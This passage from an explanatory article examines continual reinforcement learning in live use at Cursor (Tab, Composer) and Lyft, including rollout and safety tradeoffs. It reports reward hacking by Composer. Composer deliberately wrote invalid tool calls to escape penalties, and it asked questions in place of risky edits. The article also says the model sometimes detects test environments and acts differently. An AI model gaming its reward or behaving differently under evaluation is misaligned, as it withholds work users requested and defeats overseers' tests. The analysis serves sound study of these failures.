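The best policy therefore shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. (The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.) A policy gradient method makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The method needs on-policy data, so the team must release each new version to users before calculating the next update.

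The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both models received the same requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the gain came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would show 79, and users would accept about 30 and reject 49, down from 70 rejections.

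Jackson and colleagues don't report how long the comparison lasted, how uncertain the figures are, or whether the two models ran at the same time. We also can't infer much about adaptation from the result. The model clearly learned something useful from live data, but a model trained on the same data and then frozen might have done just as well.

Showing nothing earns 0 whatever users want, as "stay out" does in the two-regime example. If programmers start to welcome a kind of suggestion that Tab has stopped showing, Tab can learn this only by showing one. Tab handles so many requests that trying an unpromising suggestion once in every 100,000 would still produce 4,000 trials a day.

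### Composer

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, which can copy a programmer's computer well. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the programmer is much harder to simulate. They therefore added training on real user sessions.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) collected from sessions with the current version. The program turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. The team then tests the new version on a set of tasks and releases it if it shows no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data come entirely or almost entirely from the version being updated. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

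Jackson and colleagues don't say which algorithm the live system used. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the simulated training of a later version, which used a policy gradient method close to Dr. GRPO. The model attempts each task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others, whereas PPO uses a critic. The method does not divide the advantages by their standard deviation, because that would greatly magnify trivial differences between equally correct attempts. A live user usually receives only one attempt per request, so the live system probably needs some other way to judge whether an attempt did better than expected.

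An A/B test on Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These are small improvements in measures that matter to users. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, duration or margin of error, and they don't identify the control. If the control was the original Composer 1.5, the test included the frozen copy that the trading studies lacked, and it shows that live updates helped at least for a while.

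### Two failures of the reward

Composer also learned to earn better rewards by doing worse work. Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions Composer uses to read a file or run a command. The training program originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to write an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task.

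Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at 20% of its attempts at a hard type of task. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average. Each failure makes honest attempts less probable and everything else more probable, including broken calls. The program has thrown away the examples with broken calls, so nothing makes those calls less probable again. The team fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In this illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, so an honest attempt would again be the better choice. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

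In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could not lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never penalised asking too often. The team was monitoring the share of responses that contained edits and saw it fall steeply. They changed the reward to stabilise that share but haven't published the new rule. A small penalty for each question would be one way to do it.

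Doing nothing also earns 0 under Tab's reward. That was intentional, because Tab's users had not asked for a suggestion, whereas Composer's users had asked for an edit.

The next table shows how far the reward and the quality of the work can separate. Of every 100 requests, 60 need a safe edit, which users keep 90% of the time, and 40 need a risky one, which they keep 40% of the time. A kept edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. (The example ignores any edits that follow once the user has answered.)

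| | Always edits | Asks a question in place of each risky edit |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per request | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Share of edits that users keep | 70% | 90% |
| Edits kept per 100 requests | 70 | 54 |

The reward and the share of edits kept both rise while users get less of what they asked for, so this would look like successful adaptation on a chart of live reward.

A policy that exploits the reward earns more than its frozen copy, so comparing the two would not expose the mistake, though it can reveal that requests have become easier. Detecting the exploit requires a measure the reward leaves out, such as the editing rate or the share of examples that the program discards. Similarly, in the A/B test above, the 2.28% rise in edits that stay in the code could partly reflect more cautious editing, and the test results don't include the number of edits. The fall in dissatisfied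 messages makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, their term for this behaviour, is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught, because real users notice bad work. They describe each attempt as a bug report, but that holds only if someone reads it. Users who received broken tool calls were presumably unhappy, but the training program had deleted those examples, so their reaction did not affect the weights.

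### Lyft

Lyft's system learns the value of having a free driver at a given place and time. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* that the nearest driver is often the wrong choice, because each trip moves a driver to a new part of the city, where later riders may or may not need one.

The value $V(s)$ is the amount that a free driver in situation $s$ can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn \$300 and another earns \$150, the value there is \$225. Leaving out cancellations, a trip with fare $r$ and duration $d$ that ends in situation $s'$ has the advantage

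$$\Delta = r + \gamma^d V(s') - V(s)$$

Ignoring the discount $\gamma$, a \$45 trip from Oakland to a place worth \$200 has an advantage of \$20. A \$50 trip to a place worth only \$160 has an advantage of −\$15, so the cheaper trip is better for the driver. Every few seconds, the program gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and picks the set of matches with the highest total advantage. It then moves each value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what happened:

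$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\Delta$$

This is the same one-step error that PPO's critic uses. But Lyft has no policy network to update, because the matches follow directly from the values. Azagirre and colleagues call the method online approximate value iteration. The values are weighted sums of contributions from factors such as location, time and vehicle type. The team chose not to use a neural network because it would not be transparent enough for such a critical part of the business.

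The values respond to changing conditions. In Miami, driver values in the week of New Year's Eve started close to the previous week's. They rose above the previous week's values on New Year's Eve, when demand increased and drivers were scarce, and the two converged again over the last two days of the week.

### Why Lyft switched the whole city on and off

An ordinary A/B test would not work here. If Lyft used the new method for half its riders, it would also move drivers to better places for the other half, making the two groups look more alike than they should. The test can also exaggerate the difference if the new method takes drivers whom the control group would have used. Real World Data Science's *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a similar problem over time, since today's assignments determine where drivers are tomorrow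 and so affect riders who were never part of the test.

In a switchback experiment, everyone in a region uses the same version at the same time, and the region alternates between versions. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate the design with one-hour windows. A random draw decides whether the first hour uses the new version, and the second hour gets the opposite. The following week reverses the whole schedule, so that each version runs once in each hour of the week. Each region has its own draw.

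The effects of one window carry over into the next, because drivers stay where the previous version sent them. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new method was switched on. The team discarded data around each switch and concluded that windows had to be longer than four hours.

Suppose the new method eventually adds 10 rides an hour, and this effect builds up evenly over three hours and fades at the same rate once the method is off. With alternating one-hour windows, the effect would rise during each "on" hour and fall back during each "off" hour. Its average would be the same in both, so the experiment would show no benefit. With six-hour windows, the effect would average 7.5 rides an hour in "on" windows and 2.5 in "off" windows, a difference of half the true effect. Dropping the first three hours of every six-hour window gives the right answer of 10 but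 discards half the data. Six-hour windows also provide only 28 windows per region per week, compared with 168 one-hour windows, so the experiment has to run longer.

Discarding a few hours does not remove effects that last for weeks. If better matching persuades drivers to work more often, they will do so in both kinds of window, and comparing the windows will not show the gain. A rider who gives up on Lyft after a long wait will likewise be missing from both. Measuring these effects would require keeping whole cities on one version for months, and there are few cities to compare.

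Lyft ran its experiments for weeks in 2021 in most of its markets. The new method cut the share of requests that Lyft could find no driver for by 13%, cut riders' cancellations by 3%, and raised the share of rides with a five-star rating by 1%. Lyft estimates that these improvements were worth more than \$30 million a year in extra revenue, though that figure relies on its internal models as well as the experiments. The company introduced the method everywhere later that year.

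This is the best-designed test of the three, but the control was the old matching method, which ignored where drivers would end up. The experiment therefore measures the combined benefit of looking ahead and continual updating. A control that used last month's values without updating them would have separated the two.

Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a similar system that learns drivers' values but retrains periodically. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), on a system at the Chinese company DiDi, reports a 1.3% increase in driver income in A/B tests and improvements of up to 5.3% in major measures after full launch. Learned values seem useful for matching in both systems, but nobody has compared either system with Lyft's on the same market.

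### Later evidence

Seventeen of the 18 people who wrote Lyft's account were current or former Lyft employees, and Cursor's staff wrote both of its accounts. Behdin and colleagues use Tab and Lyft as case studies in their argument for continual learning, but repeat the companies' figures without testing them.

Results from Cursor's later models don't isolate the effect of live updates either. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the company's own test of programming tasks, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5, but it also had new training on code and a large amount of simulated practice, so the gain can't be attributed to live updates. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* attributes the next gains to larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data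 that include real sessions. A model can learn from users this way without being updated while they use it.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). By early November, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer. On 30 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor was now called Grok Build. The published results for Composer may therefore not describe what users have now.

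### Releasing a policy that keeps changing

A team that updates a live policy can limit the damage from a bad version by exposing it to real use in stages:

1. Run the new version on a fixed set of tasks and compare its scores with those of earlier versions.
2. Let it process live requests without acting on them, while the current version does the real work.
3. Give it a small, random share of real traffic.
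4. Compare its results with those of a frozen control over the same period.
5. Restore the earlier version automatically if any measure crosses a limit set in advance.

Cursor's published process includes the first stage and some A/B testing. For its fixed tasks, the company runs a pinned copy of the editor and its servers, so that changes in the score come from the model and not the surrounding software. One set of tasks checks whether the model refrains from editing when the user only asked a question. It would not catch the clarifying-question problem, because a model that never edits would pass. A model may also behave differently in a test. Federico Cassano of Cursor said in an interview with Sequoia Capital, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that the model can sometimes work out whether its environment is real and acts differently when it does.

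How much can be learned from the second stage depends on the system. Tab could generate a suggestion, keep it hidden, and compare it with what the programmer typed next. For Composer, the comparison is no longer valid after the new version's command first differs from the current version's, because the files are then not in the state the new version would have produced. Lyft could list the matches a new version would make but couldn't observe where those matches would leave its drivers an hour later.

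The third stage needs enough traffic to detect a problem. Suppose users keep 70% of edits, and a bad update lowers this by 2.28%, or 1.6 percentage points. Composer's live training raised it by the same relative amount. Each group needs about 6,600 edits before the fall equals two standard errors, and more if a few users make many of the edits. In a market, the third stage has to use whole regions or switchback windows, since changing the policy for a small share of riders would affect everyone else.

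When releases are frequent, the control has to stay frozen across many of them. If each version lowers the rate by only 0.5%, a team that compares each version with the one before would need about 137,000 edits per group to detect the drop. After 20 such releases, or about four days at five-hour intervals, the rate would be down by almost 10%. The team could detect that drop with about 400 edits per group by comparing the latest version with a copy frozen before the first of the 20.

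Setting the limit for rolling back involves the same trade-off as setting a change detector's threshold. A limit of two standard errors would reject about one harmless version in 44, or 40 a year at Composer's pace. That is a small loss if each rollback wastes only one cycle. The limit should also cover measures outside the reward, because neither of Cursor's failures showed up as a problem in the reward.

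Software teams already automate recovery from bad changes to ordinary code. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* describes a Cursor tool, released in September 2026, that watches each change as it goes live, flags regressions and acts to restore a healthy state. To roll back a learning policy, the team has to restore the optimizer's running averages as well as the old weights, and remove the data that the bad version collected, or the next update may repeat the mistake. Rolling back the policy does not recover files that the agent has deleted. If the environment has changed in the meantime, the earlier version may no longer suit it.

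### Is a fixed policy safer?

Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively, list its failures and establish its performance limits before release. A policy that changes every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions a year, and each gets only the tests that fit into five hours. Lyft's values change every few seconds, so nobody can test each version.

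They reply that a fixed policy doesn't stay safe. As conditions change, it either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They add that a learner could adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch, and they cite a large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that safety requires adaptation.

A test covers only the conditions it included, so a robot that passed every test with new joints may be dangerous once they have worn. But the literature on safe learning mostly concerns how to make learning less dangerous, not whether a learner is safer than a fixed policy. Continual learning also still required people to intervene. Cursor's engineers had to repair the reward twice, and a frozen Composer would not have started writing broken tool calls to avoid a penalty. The three deployments provide two documented cases of harm from live learning but no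 measurement of how quickly a frozen version would have degraded. This evidence is lopsided because a company that updates every few hours never sees its old versions fail.

Systems that keep learning in live use can still be tested, at least in part. Composer's policy is fixed between releases, and the team tests each version before users receive it. Lyft can't test each update this way, but its learned values only rank the possible matches. A separate program decides which pairs to consider and never gives a driver two riders at once, regardless of the values. Engineers can test those rules thoroughly because learning doesn't change them. A badly wrong value can therefore cause a poor match or a long wait, but not an impossible assignment.

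The risk of updating a policy in live use depends largely on how much harm one bad action can do and how soon someone notices. A programmer sees a bad suggestion from Tab immediately and ignores it, so frequent updates carry little risk. If a robot arm can injure someone with one wrong movement, a bad update may go unnoticed until someone is hurt. It is safer to train new versions of the robot's policy away from the live system, test each one before release, and have the robot stop when its joints or surroundings go outside the tested range.
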